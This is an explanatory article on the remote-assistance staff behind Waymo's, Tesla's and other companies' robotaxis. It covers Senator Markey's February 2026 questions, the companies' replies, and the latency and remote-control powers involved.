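# Waymo's and Tesla's February 2026 filings on remote assistance for robotaxis

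## Remote assistance and the two filings of February 2026

Remote assistance is help that people in an operations centre give a self-driving vehicle while its software keeps driving. A robotaxi, a taxi with nobody at the wheel, may come upon a closed street or a scene its software cannot interpret. The software then sends pictures and a question to a person, perhaps hundreds of miles away, who answers or suggests a way round. Robotaxi companies have worked like this for years, but until 2026 they had told the public little about how many people do this job, where they work, and what they can make a car do.

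Two documents from February 2026 made some of this public. Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, wrote a ten-page letter about its remote staff to Edward Markey, a Democratic US senator who had asked about them. Tesla, the electric car maker, filed six pages of comments on California's rules for ride services with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid passenger service in the state. Only one paragraph and one footnote of those comments cover remote staff. Wired reported on both documents on February 23.

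### Who is driving

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a car without a human driver. Waymo calls its ADS the Waymo Driver. An ADS performs the dynamic driving task, which consists of steering, braking and accelerating from moment to moment, watching the road, and responding to what happens there. The task does not include choosing the destination, so a passenger who changes the address during a trip is not performing it.

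The industry grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, using a scale from the engineering body SAE International. At Level 2, the system can steer, brake and accelerate, but a human driver must supervise it at all times. For example, a commuter's car may keep its lane and distance on a motorway, but the commuter still has to watch and step in when needed. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is also a Level 2 system, although it handles city streets as well. Tesla (2026) wrote in comments to the CPUC on January 30 that a human must sit in the driver's seat "prepared to take control of the vehicle at all times".

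At Level 4, the system drives alone within set conditions, such as a mapped part of one city. If it cannot continue, it has to bring the car to a safe stop, which engineers call a minimal risk condition, without human help. A Waymo carrying a passenger with the driver's seat empty is a common example. A car's level depends on whether a human has to be ready to catch its mistakes, not on how smoothly it drives.

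Remote assistance is information or advice that a person elsewhere sends to the ADS while the ADS keeps driving. Aurora (2026), a developer of driverless trucks, compared its specialists to the dispatchers who have long advised truck drivers. The specialists can help the truck with an unusual road closure, but the truck follows a suggestion only if and when it can do so safely.

Remote driving, also called teleoperation or tele-driving, means that a person elsewhere performs some or all of the dynamic driving task. A delayed signal can therefore cause a crash, as it can with a radio-controlled toy car. When a person advises an ADS instead, late advice should only leave the car waiting.

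Companies that depend on remote assistance helped draw this distinction. Waymo and Aurora both pointed Markey to a 2023 best-practice document by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, and Aurora wrote that it had "led the charge" for clear definitions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which permits the testing and deployment of autonomous vehicles, uses the looser term "remote operator". Tesla pointed out in its January comments that a remote operator may or may not be able to perform the dynamic driving task.

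The names companies use for the job are no more helpful. Waymo calls these workers "agents", and Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox calls them "TeleGuidance tacticians". Motional, another robotaxi developer, told Markey that it did not use remote assistance operators, only "Remote Vehicle Assistance".

### Markey's questions

On February 3, 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent letters to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. In his letter to Waymo, he wrote that every maker and operator of autonomous vehicles relies on remote staff, and he complained that the companies had disclosed very little about them (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

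Markey worried most about the distance between the cars and the remote staff. Signals take time to travel between them, a delay called latency, so a person far away might give guidance based on pictures that are already out of date. Markey cited research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds was enough to reduce driving performance. Judging by its title, that research was about teleoperation, so it is more relevant to remote driving than to advice. Markey also feared that hostile actors could seize a centre abroad and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". This fear also assumes that the staff or their equipment can drive the cars.

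In the same letter, Markey stated as fact that remote staff do not directly control steering, braking or acceleration. The worst dangers on the list would then be unlikely. But he added that the difference between operating a car and giving its ADS specific directives can be hard to tell in practice, and the rest of his case depends on that point. On this view, people who influence how a car drives should meet the standards for drivers. Markey objected that many of them need no driver's licence, that no federal or state law explicitly required them to be sober on duty, and that they may receive video and sound from inside the car. He compared them to aircraft dispatchers, a regulated profession whose members plan flights from the ground jointly with the captain.

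The letter contains 14 questions, eleven of them under the first number:

- 1(a) and 1(b): what remote staff may do, and whether they ever tele-drive a vehicle.
- 1(c): how often remote sessions happen, for example per mile or per trip, and what share of them changes the vehicle's plan.
- 1(d) and 1(e): how many staff there are and where, with details of any outside the United States.
- 1(f): the average and worst-case delay for each centre, both before a person begins to help and before the vehicle acts on the help.
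- 1(g), 1(h) and 1(i): driver's licences, background screening, and safeguards against intoxication.
- 1(j) and 1(k): cybersecurity, and how the company logs and reviews what remote staff do.
- 2: every recorded crash, near miss or disengagement in which remote assistance played a causal or contributory part.
- 3: training, monitoring, shift lengths and fatigue.
- 4: copies of internal policies, including the number of vehicles per operator and the plan for a lost connection.

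Markey asked for written answers by February 17.

### The hearing and the argument over the word "driver"

At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing the next day, Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, testified that some of the company's remote staff work in the Philippines. Under questioning from Markey, Waymo maintained that these staff "provide guidance" and "do not remotely drive the vehicles", and that the vehicle is always in charge of the dynamic driving task.

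A day later, Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, criticized those answers in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, starting with the phrase "in charge". A system can be in charge of a task while somebody else performs part of it. If the car cannot tell what colour a traffic light is showing and a person at a screen supplies the answer, that person has done some of the driving, because watching the road and responding to it are by definition part of the dynamic driving task.

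Waymo had also described the human's answer as one additional input among others. Koopman replied that for decades an accelerator pedal has been one input to a computer that controls how much power goes to the wheels, yet nobody doubts that the person pressing it is a driver. He also suggested that a Waymo might count as a Level 2 vehicle for the few tens of seconds it waits for help, and as Level 4 again afterwards.

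The Level 2 suggestion is the weaker part of this. A Level 2 driver has to watch constantly and catch the system's mistakes. Waymo told Markey two weeks later that its agents handle one request and then move on to another car, and that the requests are not meant to help with collision avoidance, which the ADS handles alone.

The traffic light case is harder to answer. Waymo's main reply is that the ADS can reject advice it judges unsafe. That protects people only when the car's own sensors can contradict the advice, and they may not be able to when the light is unclear. Whether the remote assistant is a "driver" matters mostly for the law, because licensing, jurisdiction and blame depend on it. For safety, as Koopman also wrote, the car and the remote assistant should be judged together.

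Members of Congress paid more attention to the remote workers in the Philippines than to the definition of remote assistance. On February 16, Buddy Carter, a House Republican, asked Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy in a letter to open an investigation. Carter warned that people abroad might influence or even directly control vehicles on US streets, and that they might not understand English or American road signs and traffic law (Office of Representative Buddy Carter, 2026). He also asked whether foreign personnel could record or listen to conversations in the cars. The letter contains no evidence of direct control, which Waymo had denied at the hearing. The only crash it cites, an eight-vehicle collision in California in October 2025, involved a commercial driver and no remote staff. The Transportation Department would answer Carter, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote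 assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

### Waymo's reply

Ryan McNamara, Waymo's global head of operations, signed the company's reply to Markey on February 17, the deadline. He described a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles in six US cities and more than 400,000 paid trips a week. His central statement, in answer to question 1(a), was that agents advise the ADS when it requests advice but "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle".

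Koopman had asked whether Waymo had ever denied in writing that its assistants are drivers. A reader as skeptical as Koopman could still question the word "directly", but McNamara also wrote "We do not utilize remote drivers", without that qualifier. The letter does include one partial exception, a tool that senior US staff could use to move a stopped car slowly off a fast road, which Waymo had used only in training.

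McNamara, a former Navy pilot, rejected the comparison with aircraft dispatchers because dispatchers follow a flight for its whole duration, whereas a Waymo agent watches no particular car and typically spends seconds on a request. This is a fair correction about the work itself, but it does not address Markey's reason for the comparison, which was that dispatchers influence a journey from far away and the law regulates them for it.

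On the same day as the letter, Waymo published a short blog post, *Advice, not control* (2026), which gives the main figures on staff and signal delay and links to the full reply. The post refers to assistance "based abroad" but does not name the Philippines, which McNamara had mentioned to Markey several times.

In its letter, Waymo refused to provide the specific data and documents that Markey had requested under 1(c), 2 and 4, calling them confidential business information. Under 1(f), it gave typical signal delays but not the worst case. The letter therefore has useful information about who the agents are and how the system is supposed to work, but little about how often the cars need help or what has gone wrong when they received it.

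### Tesla's comments in a California rulemaking

Tesla's February document came out of a different process, Rulemaking 25-08-013, which the CPUC (2025) opened in August 2025 to write rules for passenger service in autonomous vehicles. The proceeding also covers driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's. In January 2026, Administrative Law Judge Robert Mason sent the participating companies questions on topics including airports, unaccompanied children, customer support and the use of Level 2 software in paid rides. Tesla answered on January 30. In the February document, it replied to what other companies had written, especially Waymo.

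Tesla's reply comments carry three dates, which can make them look like more than one filing. Tesla dated them Friday, February 13, and the CPUC stamped them February 17. Mason (2026) accepted them on February 18 in *Email Ruling Granting Request to Late File Reply Comments by Tesla, Incorporated*. A consultant had apologised on Tesla's behalf, explaining that technical difficulties had caused the upload to miss the five o'clock deadline on the 13th by a few seconds.

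Tesla (2026) wrote that the California DMV requires remote operators to hold US driver's licences and complete training, and that Tesla goes further by employing them only within the United States. It listed the advantages it sees in this, including familiarity with local driving customs, better network connections, lower cybersecurity risk and public trust, but gave no figures for any of them. The San Francisco power outage of December 2025 prompted Tesla's comments on remote staff. Waymo's cars sent more requests during the outage than its staff could answer promptly, but moving staff from one country to another does not by itself increase their number. Tesla did not mention the Philippines, but the reference was clear nine days after Peña's testimony.

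In the footnote, Tesla wrote that it had operated "an autonomous rideshare service" in Austin, Texas, since June 2025, that remote operators in Austin support it, and that others in the San Francisco Bay Area back them up. The remote operators described in this California filing therefore work for a service in Texas. Tesla's rides in California also have some remote support, but of a different kind. According to Tesla's January comments, after a crash the car automatically opens a voice link to a remote team that can tell the passenger how to get out.

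Tesla did not disclose in the February comments how many remote operators it had, how often they stepped in, or what they could make a car do. The comments do not establish whether the operators could drive a car remotely. They describe Tesla's remote operations less fully than Waymo's letter describes Waymo's.

In most of the remaining pages, Tesla opposed two proposals from Waymo. The first would require carriers to notify riders and obtain their consent before any trip in a car with Level 2 software. Tesla accepted advance notice, and its customers in California already agree to terms of service that mention the software. It also wrote that a driver should respect a passenger's request for manual driving, but it opposed a duty to obtain consent. It argued that at Level 2 the driver decides whether to switch the system on, and that making this decision depend on the passenger's consent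 would contradict what Level 2 means. It added that requiring consent might confuse questions of liability, and that consent could be hard to obtain from some passengers with disabilities or a different first language.

The SAE scale describes how a human and a machine share the driving. It has no bearing on what a company may promise a customer before the trip, so it supports Tesla's argument less than Tesla wanted. Tesla had also already conceded that a passenger may ask for the software to stay off. The practical difficulties are real, but they would also be objections to many of the consents that companies routinely collect in an app.

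Waymo's second proposal would forbid carriers from marketing a Level 2 service as "driverless", "self-driving" or "robotaxi". Tesla answered that a CPUC rule would be redundant because California already prohibits false and misleading advertising through a DMV regulation and the vehicle, civil and business codes. It also argued that such a rule would exceed the commission's powers over autonomous vehicles, because state law does not count Level 2 cars as autonomous vehicles. Those general laws exist, but under them someone must decide case by case whether "robotaxi" misleads a passenger who then finds a driver in the car, and Waymo wanted the commission to settle the question once. Waymo also had a commercial interest in the outcome, since it competes in the Bay Area with a service that uses the word "robotaxi" and employs human drivers.

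### A driver in California, an autonomous service in Texas

Tesla could describe one of its services as autonomous and the other as not autonomous in the same document because the two operate under different permissions. To carry the public in autonomous vehicles in California, a company needs a DMV permit and then a separate CPUC permit, as the CPUC explained when it granted Waymo one of its permits. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) lists Tesla among the companies allowed to test with a safety driver, which is an early step. But in its January comments, Tesla told the CPUC that it lacked the permits for an autonomous ride service. All its paid rides in the state had a driver in the driver's seat and used Level 2 software, under a charter-party carrier permit.

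Tesla holds the same kind of permit as a limousine company. In March 2026 Pat Tsen, a deputy executive director at the CPUC, told a podcast host who had described a paid "robotaxi" ride in San Francisco that "Tesla is not operating an autonomous vehicle service." EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms*, which reported the exchange, explained that the person at the wheel is therefore legally the driver and that Tesla does not have to send the CPUC the reports on trips, mileage and stopped vehicles that Waymo must send. The same article wrongly stated that Tesla's February filing put the Austin service at Level 2 with drivers in the cars. Tesla described only its California service as Level 2 and called the Austin service autonomous.

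Tesla called its Austin robotaxis autonomous, but in February 2026 a human still rode in the passenger seat or followed in a chase car, as dshr (2026) noted on a technology blog the day after Wired's report. The label could still be accurate, since a company can put a monitor in a car that drives itself, but remote staff were not yet the only people on hand when something went wrong.

By late summer that had changed. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, wrote on August 20 that the Austin fleet seemed to be operating fully autonomously. By Tesla's own count, its cars had driven 380,000 miles without a monitor on board by late July and more than a million by September 3, according to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. Waymo's fleet was already driving about a million miles every two days in February. Nevada's transportation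 authority has approved Tesla for a much larger service of up to 5,000 fully autonomous vehicles in and around Las Vegas during the first year of its permit, and Waymo for up to 1,000, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026).

Tesla's position in California seems not to have changed. In early December 2026 the CPUC made it easier for holders of its autonomous permits to serve airports. *特斯拉没进加州自动驾驶许可名单，还能跑机场吗？* (洗车日, 2026), published on the Chinese portal Sina, reported that Waymo could benefit but Tesla could not, because Tesla was still missing from the permit list and its Bay Area cars still had human drivers. The article carries a notice that AI generated it from public information, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with what Tesla wrote in January and what Tsen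 said in March.

### Tesla's answer to Markey in March

Waymo wrote to a single senator, who could not compel an answer on his own, and it withheld what it preferred not to disclose. Tesla wrote to a state commission on matters where it wanted a particular result. Each company chose its wording and what to leave out. Neither February document was sent to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator for vehicle safety, or answered questions the agency had set.

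Tesla replied to Markey in a letter dated March 26, more than five weeks after the deadline. Aurora and Waymo had replied on time, and the other four companies replied on March 3. Karen Steakley, a policy director at Tesla, answered ten of Markey's 14 questions but not 1(c), 1(f), 2 or 4, citing trade secrets and confidential business practices.

The March letter is much more detailed than the February comments. Steakley listed commands that remote operators can send to a car, described the operators' shifts and training, and disclosed that in rare cases they may take direct control of a vehicle at low speed, which is remote driving. Markey had written on February 3 that remote staff do not directly control steering, braking or acceleration, which was wrong for Tesla.

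## How a Waymo asks for help and how long an answer takes

An ordinary request for remote assistance starts with the car. *Fleet response* (2024), an illustrated explainer on Waymo's blog, gives the most practical description of what follows. Waymo then called remote assistance "fleet response". Its cars drove tens of thousands of miles a day with nobody at the wheel at the time, and well over half a million by February 2026, but the process seems to have stayed broadly the same. McNamara used two of the explainer's videos as examples in his letter to Markey.

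### One request, step by step

In the explainer's example, a Waymo approaches a construction site where the traffic cones stand in an unusual pattern. The cones seem to close or shift a lane, but the ADS can't determine with confidence which lane, so it sends a question to remote assistance for a person to confirm.

Software then matches the request with a free agent whom Waymo has certified for that type of request. The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional drawing of what the car has detected around it, and can rewind the video to see how the scene developed. The agent can also compare the video with the drawing, and may understand why the car needed help if, for example, a cone appears in the video but not in the drawing.

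The answer can be very short. Requests are often multiple-choice questions, according to a Waymo statement in The Autopian's *A lot of the reactions to Waymo AVs using human intervention*. When cones close a lane, the agent only has to indicate which lane is closed, and the ADS works out its own path. An agent can also ask the car to use a particular lane. In the most complicated scenes, the agent proposes a path for the car to evaluate.

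While it waits, the ADS remains in control and keeps using its sensor data. When the answer arrives, it checks the suggestion against the current scene. *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* (Miller, 2026) describes a similar case with cones, in which the agent replies that the right lane is closed and the left lane is open. The ADS checks whether its sensors have a clear view of the left lane, whether that lane is free of obstacles, and whether the answer fits the rest of the scene. If all three are true, the car drives on. Otherwise, the ADS can ask for clarification or refuse the advice and stay where it is.

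Miller, who writes a transport newsletter, worked from public information, so this list of checks is a reasonable reconstruction, not a disclosure by Waymo. The cones present the same difficulty as Koopman's traffic light. Sensors can show that the left lane is empty, but perhaps not that the cones leave it open to traffic. A 2026 federal investigation of a Waymo that passed a school bus in Austin concerned this kind of weakness.

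The ADS can also accept a suggestion but delay acting on it. McNamara described to Markey one of the explainer's videos, in which an agent suggests a route and the car waits because the ADS has detected a cyclist who will soon be in the way. When the road clears, the car backs up to make space. The agent then proposes that it merge back onto the road, and it does. The video fairly illustrates how advice that is a few seconds old can be harmless if the car doesn't follow it blindly. But Waymo chose the example, and the car's sensors are good at detecting a cyclist in plain view.

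After the car proceeds, the agent returns to what Waymo calls the "work assignment pool". If the problem persists, the car may stop and stay stopped, and Waymo's roadside staff may have to drive it away.

### What the requests are about

Some requests don't involve driving, such as the simple checks McNamara listed on whether anybody is in the car and whether the cabin is clean. In more complex cases, a person suggests a path around an obstacle. The Event Response Team, Waymo's senior staff in the United States, handles collisions and dealings with the police.

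Some requests are more for permission than for information. In another scene in the explainer, an agent's guidance helps a Waymo make room for a truck on a blocked, narrow street. Waymo noted there that its cars do not traditionally cross private driveways, so the car might detect a driveway and still not use it unless a person suggests it.

May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, described this kind of help more openly. It told Markey that its staff can suggest or approve choices that take the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior", though its ADS still has to validate each suggestion and can reject, adjust or delay it. Waymo's usual term for such help, "context", is too weak, because the person is relaxing a limit on the car's behaviour, which has more effect than describing a scene.

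### Nobody watches the car

Waymo says its agents don't monitor particular cars, and its staffing numbers support this. About 70 agents are on duty at any time, so each would have to monitor more than 40 cars if the whole fleet were on the road.

Under this arrangement, the cars do not depend on a bored person noticing a problem while monitoring many screens, but the process begins only if the ADS recognises that a scene is ambiguous. If it misreads the scene with high confidence, it sends no question and no agent looks. Miller touched on this problem when he wrote that a well-designed system "will (or rather should)" recognise the limits of its competence.

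Waymo handles collisions differently, because a person should hear about a collision even when the car is not uncertain. Waymo designed its collision alerts to reach staff in about 100 milliseconds so that they can confirm what happened. The car should pull over even if they don't confirm it.

McNamara also claimed that the ADS resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before an agent provides an answer. For example, a car might send a request because a delivery van is blocking the street. If the van drives off while the agent is still looking at the video, the ADS can continue without an answer.

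The claim is weak evidence of the cars' independence, because Waymo also wrote that the ADS may send a request when it could confidently proceed without one. A system that sends requests early and often will resolve many of them itself. Judging the cars' independence would require knowing both the share they resolve and how readily they send requests, and McNamara gave neither number. The requests that agents do answer are probably the harder ones, and they are the ones where the quality and speed of the answer matter.

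### Tesla's queue and other variations

Tesla's arrangement sounds similar. According to Tesla's March letter, its remote operators monitor a queue of help requests, which can come from either the automated driving system or a passenger. Internal software assigns operators to cars, and operators cannot connect to a car whenever they like. A passenger who asks for help can talk with the operator over a voice link.

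Tesla's account of the queue differs from an earlier outside description. Five weeks before the letter, Miller wrote that Tesla used people in Austin to monitor the fleet remotely and intervene when cars got stuck, but warned that the details were opaque. Tesla's account is the better guide to how the work is organised because it is more specific and comes from the company itself. It does not cover what the operator sees on screen, how many requests resolve without an operator's help, or how long an answer takes.

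At Motional, the car does more before a person joins. It stops safely and sends a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked pick-up area. Approving a plan should be quicker than drawing one, but a busy agent might approve too readily. However, Motional reported no crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part.

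Zoox wrote that its staff monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until the ADS requests help. They can then see and hear what the ADS does, and see what it intends to do next. Showing the ADS's next move would be valuable in any remote assistance tool, because it would help a person catch a bad plan before the car carries it out.

### Latency, response time and standing still

Waymo gave a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, so half of transmissions take longer. These figures leave out the time to assign the request and the time an agent takes to think. People often call all of these "delay", though they differ greatly in length.

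Waymo compared these figures to the blink of an eye, which it put at 100 to 400 milliseconds. The comparison is accurate for one direction, but a picture has to travel to the agent and the answer has to travel back. If both directions take about as long, the round trip is around 300 milliseconds for a US centre and around 500, longer than a blink, for one in the Philippines.

The response time runs from the request to the answer, including transmission both ways and the time the agent spends reviewing the scene and entering a reply. McNamara wrote that this takes "a matter of seconds" on average. That could mean three seconds or thirty, and an average doesn't show how long the slowest responses take.

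A short calculation shows which of these matters more. At 25 miles per hour, a typical city speed, a car covers about 11.2 metres per second. The distance it travels during a delay is its speed multiplied by the delay:

- In 150 milliseconds, the car covers about 1.7 metres.
- In 250 milliseconds, it covers about 2.8 metres.
- In 5 seconds, it covers about 56 metres.

Using an agent in the Philippines instead of Arizona therefore adds about 1.1 metres of travel each way, or 2.2 metres for the round trip. The five-second response time is an assumption, since Waymo gave no exact figure. Even if the agent answered in two seconds, the car would travel 22 metres in that time. The time a human needs to understand the scene is at least ten times the extra round-trip delay to the Philippines.

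A car waiting for an answer may be crawling or stopped. The third quantity, the time it stands still, can be shorter or much longer than the response time. It is zero if the ADS keeps driving while it waits. It grows if the ADS rejects the first suggestion, if the scene requires a second request, or if somebody has to come and collect the car. Koopman, an outsider, estimated that a request takes a few tens of seconds, counting the whole period in which the car seeks help.

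Other people on the road care most about this standstill. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that police had to move a Waymo themselves at the scene of a shooting in Austin, an episode that Waymo said lasted less than three minutes. Three minutes is a long time for officers trying to secure a street, and it is 720 times the median latency from the Philippines. The wait can grow further in a citywide emergency. During San Francisco's December 2025 power outage, Waymo's cars stood longer than usual while confirming the state of dark intersections, according to a company spokesman cited in The Spokesman-Review.

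Neither company's letter gives the average or maximum time its cars stand still. Either number would be more useful to a fire chief than the millisecond figures in the letters.

### Markey's 300 milliseconds

The political argument has nevertheless been mainly about latency. The 300-millisecond sentence in Markey's February letter is based on a 2019 study by Stefan Neumeier and five colleagues in Ingolstadt, Germany. Neumeier's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios*, describes the experiment again and reprints the paper.

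Twenty-eight licensed drivers used a simulator with three monitors, a steering wheel and pedals. They drove along a simple winding road, steered in a zigzag between pylons, and parked between other vehicles. The researchers delayed the controls by 0, 150 or 300 milliseconds and the picture by the same amount, which added 0, 300 or 600 milliseconds in total to the simulator's own delay of about 67 milliseconds. Every participant drove with every delay. On a longer road, the delay changed during the drive.

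Among the pylons, participants steered more sharply as the delay increased, and at the largest delay they left the lane significantly more often. On the winding road, they drove about as well with a total delay of 300 milliseconds as with no added delay, but worse with 600. Their parking did not differ significantly. Their median workload score rose from 4.5 with no added delay to 7.5 at 300 milliseconds and 13 at 600.

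Neumeier concluded that a round trip below 300 milliseconds is sufficient for skilled and trained remote drivers, and that even the largest delay might be acceptable at slow speeds. Neumeier treats these as first tendencies because the study had few participants, scenarios and delays. Markey's sentence fairly summarizes part of this. But *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a later report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on the companies' answers, went further, stating that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. This has some support, since Neumeier wrote that even the smaller delay could be too much for a safe drive among the pylons, but that finding does not extend to driving in general.

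The 300 milliseconds in the study are for a round trip, whereas the companies' figures are mostly one-way. Waymo's 250 milliseconds for its Philippine centres is equivalent to a round trip of about 500 milliseconds, well over Markey's limit of 300. Waymo's US centres would be right at the limit.

This would be a strong argument against letting those agents drive, but the study did not test people who only advise an ADS. More recent research, such as *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026), has also looked at remote driving. Markey's office acknowledged in its report that no research or federal standard has identified a latency at which remote assistance becomes dangerous.

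The study is more relevant to Tesla than to Waymo, because Tesla's operators can sometimes drive a car directly. They are allowed to do so only at low speed, where Neumeier found little harm from delay. But Tesla gave Markey no latency figures, so outsiders can't compare its delays with those in the study.

### Does distance matter?

Of the other six companies, Aurora also gave no figures, and several supplied theirs only when Markey's staff wrote to them again in March. The table shows one-way latencies from the report.

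| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | Not given |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to staff, 80 ms back | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | Not given |

Motional's staff all work in Las Vegas, yet video from its cars takes longer to reach them than Waymo's takes to reach the Philippines. Instructions from Motional's staff to its cars have the shortest delay in the table. This is probably because the car has to compress and send large amounts of video but receives only short instructions. Neumeier and colleagues measured a median round trip of about 55 milliseconds on mobile networks, so the radio link alone would not explain most of these figures. The companies may also have measured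 different things, so the ranking is only a rough guide.

Waymo told Markey that physical distance is "significantly less important than network distance", meaning the route data takes and the equipment along it. As evidence, McNamara wrote that the company's US centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. Markey's office replied that Waymo's own numbers undermine the claim, because latency is two-thirds higher abroad than in the US.

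Both arguments are incomplete. Light in a glass fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so an extra 1,000 miles adds only about 8 milliseconds, which would hardly be noticeable in figures rounded to 150. That proves little about the Philippines, which Axios put at 8,500 miles away. A signal needs at least 68 milliseconds to travel that far, even on a perfectly straight cable. Distance alone could therefore explain well over half of the 100-millisecond gap, and Markey is right that it matters for latency. But the gap is small compared with the seconds an agent needs to answer.

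Markey's office misplaced the risk when it also argued that, if a car is suddenly in danger and needs guidance, "every second — or millisecond — counts".

A person who needs seconds to answer cannot help with a danger that develops within tenths of a second, whatever country they work from. Another tenth of a second of delay makes little difference when the car can safely wait for seconds.

Advice can still go out of date, mainly while the agent is thinking. A traffic light may change after the agent looks at it but before the answer arrives. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality, even if staff had seen old pictures or heard old sound. This safeguard works only if the car detects the conflict. May Mobility described a simpler precaution, which is to block commands that have expired. An expiry time works even when the car's sensors don't detect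 that the advice is wrong, but May Mobility did not disclose how long its commands remain valid.

Markey's question 1(f) asked for a more useful number, one that included the wait for a person. McNamara defined latency more narrowly and gave exact figures for that, but described the period that includes the human only as "a matter of seconds". The report from Markey's office then compared the companies by the narrower figure. His office also announced that he would soon introduce legislation with standards for latency. If those standards limited only transmission time, the longest part of the wait would remain unregulated.

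Picture quality may matter as much as speed when a remote worker has to interpret a row of cones. Neumeier tested picture quality for remote driving in an online survey, using street scenes from a Waymo dataset at different levels of video compression. Seventy participants gave usable ratings of whether they could control a car with the pictures. At least one version was good enough for eight of the ten scenes, but no version was good enough for a suburban road on a rainy night or a highway in rain at dawn or dusk. The participants were not trained remote staff, and giving advice may require less detail than driving. Markey did not ask about picture quality, and none of the companies gave figures for it.

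### When the connection fails

Waymo wrote that a car that loses contact with remote assistance can keep driving until it finds an appropriate place to pull over. If the connection is only slow, agents have instructions to escalate the problem. If a whole centre goes offline, the system automatically reassigns its work to another, which is one reason Waymo gives for having four locations.

Other companies described similar plans. Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe if a specialist does not respond "for whatever reason", which covers a busy specialist as well as a broken connection. The truck might then pull off the freeway. Motional's cars move to or stay in a safe position and come to a controlled stop, and Nuro's go to a safe state after a total loss of connection. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi can operate fully without a connection, including pulling over by itself. In its letter,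 Tesla did not describe what its robotaxi does when the connection fails. It wrote only that the system checks the quality of the connection before accepting commands from an operator who wants to move the car directly.

Markey's office interpreted the plan to pull over when a car loses its connection as an admission that the cars rely on remote staff. This is only partly convincing. Motional wrote that it stops its cars out of caution and to keep track of its fleet, which a company might reasonably do even if the car could finish the trip. But a robotaxi that stops whenever it loses its connection still depends on that connection to provide a service.

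The report's other, stronger objection is that a plan to pull over works only if the car can do so without advice. It probably can on an open road, but a car that loses its connection on a blocked, narrow street, just after requesting help to get out, may have nowhere to pull over. It can stop where it is, which protects the passengers from a bad manoeuvre but may block an ambulance. None of the seven companies told Markey how often its cars had lost the connection while waiting for an answer.

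## What remote staff can make the car do

A remote worker's power over a stuck robotaxi depends on the company. The weakest power is to answer a question, such as which lane is closed. Some workers can also approve a plan that the automated driving system proposes, or suggest a path themselves. Others can send a single command, such as to back up a short distance. The strongest power is to move the car directly.

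The automated driving system can reject bad advice from remote staff, but it may not protect the car when one of them moves it directly, and that person's mistake can then cause a collision.

### What the seven companies allow

All seven companies that replied to Markey let their staff give the vehicle information or advice, and Aurora allows nothing more. Aurora built its system without remote control of a truck's steering, braking or acceleration. Nuro called its staff's contributions "limited, structured input" and wrote that its automated driving system overrides any input that could create a safety risk. It gave no examples of this input, so it is hard to tell whether its staff can suggest a path.

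At May Mobility, staff can approve a choice the vehicle proposes or suggest another, but they have "zero direct access to controls". Zoox's staff can assess a scene or suggest a path. Motional's agents can approve or suggest a path and, in unusual cases such as an emergency scene, direct a car to move or to stop safely. These directions are closer to commands than to advice, although Motional wrote that its ADS still carries out the manoeuvre and "cannot cede driving authority to a remote operator".

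The table shows the strongest power that each company described to Markey.

| Company | Strongest power described | Can staff drive the vehicle remotely? |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Making a suggestion | No |
| Nuro | "Limited, structured input" | No |
| May Mobility | Approving or suggesting a driving choice | No |
| Zoox | Suggesting a path | No |
| Motional | Directing the car to move or stop | No |
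| Waymo | Prompting a stopped car forward at 2 mph | No, according to Waymo |
| Tesla | Direct control at up to 10 mph | Yes, as a last resort |

These are the companies' own descriptions, though an outside auditor also classed Waymo's work as assistance.

### Waymo's 2 mph tool

In ordinary service, Waymo's agents can at most suggest a path. McNamara described one further power in his letter. If a car has stopped on a high-speed road in the lane next to the shoulder, a specially trained member of the US-based Event Response Team could prompt it to move forward at 2 mph for a short distance, at fixed steering angles, until it is fully on the shoulder. McNamara called the tool an additional safeguard for rare situations and wrote that Waymo had never used it outside training.

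The purpose is sensible, because a stationary car in a fast lane is in danger from the traffic behind it, and anyone sent to collect it would be too. The low speed also makes signal delay much less important, because a car travelling at 2 mph moves only about 13 centimetres during Waymo's typical US latency of 150 milliseconds.

Just before describing the tool, McNamara wrote that there are no "humans who are able to start driving an AV remotely". That is consistent with the tool's description only if prompting a car forward doesn't count as driving it. The agent decides that the car should move, while the tool fixes the speed and restricts the steering. McNamara did not explain who chooses the steering angles, or whether the ADS would brake for a person standing on the shoulder.

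If the ADS still monitors the road and can block the movement, the agent is only sending a command, and McNamara's statement is accurate. If it doesn't, the agent has to watch for obstacles and respond to them, which is part of the dynamic driving task. Waymo would then have people who can drive a car remotely, if only for a few metres. The word "prompt" suggests that the ADS stays in control. But the tool would be most useful when the ADS can't get off the road by itself, so it matters which of the ADS's checks still work in that situation.

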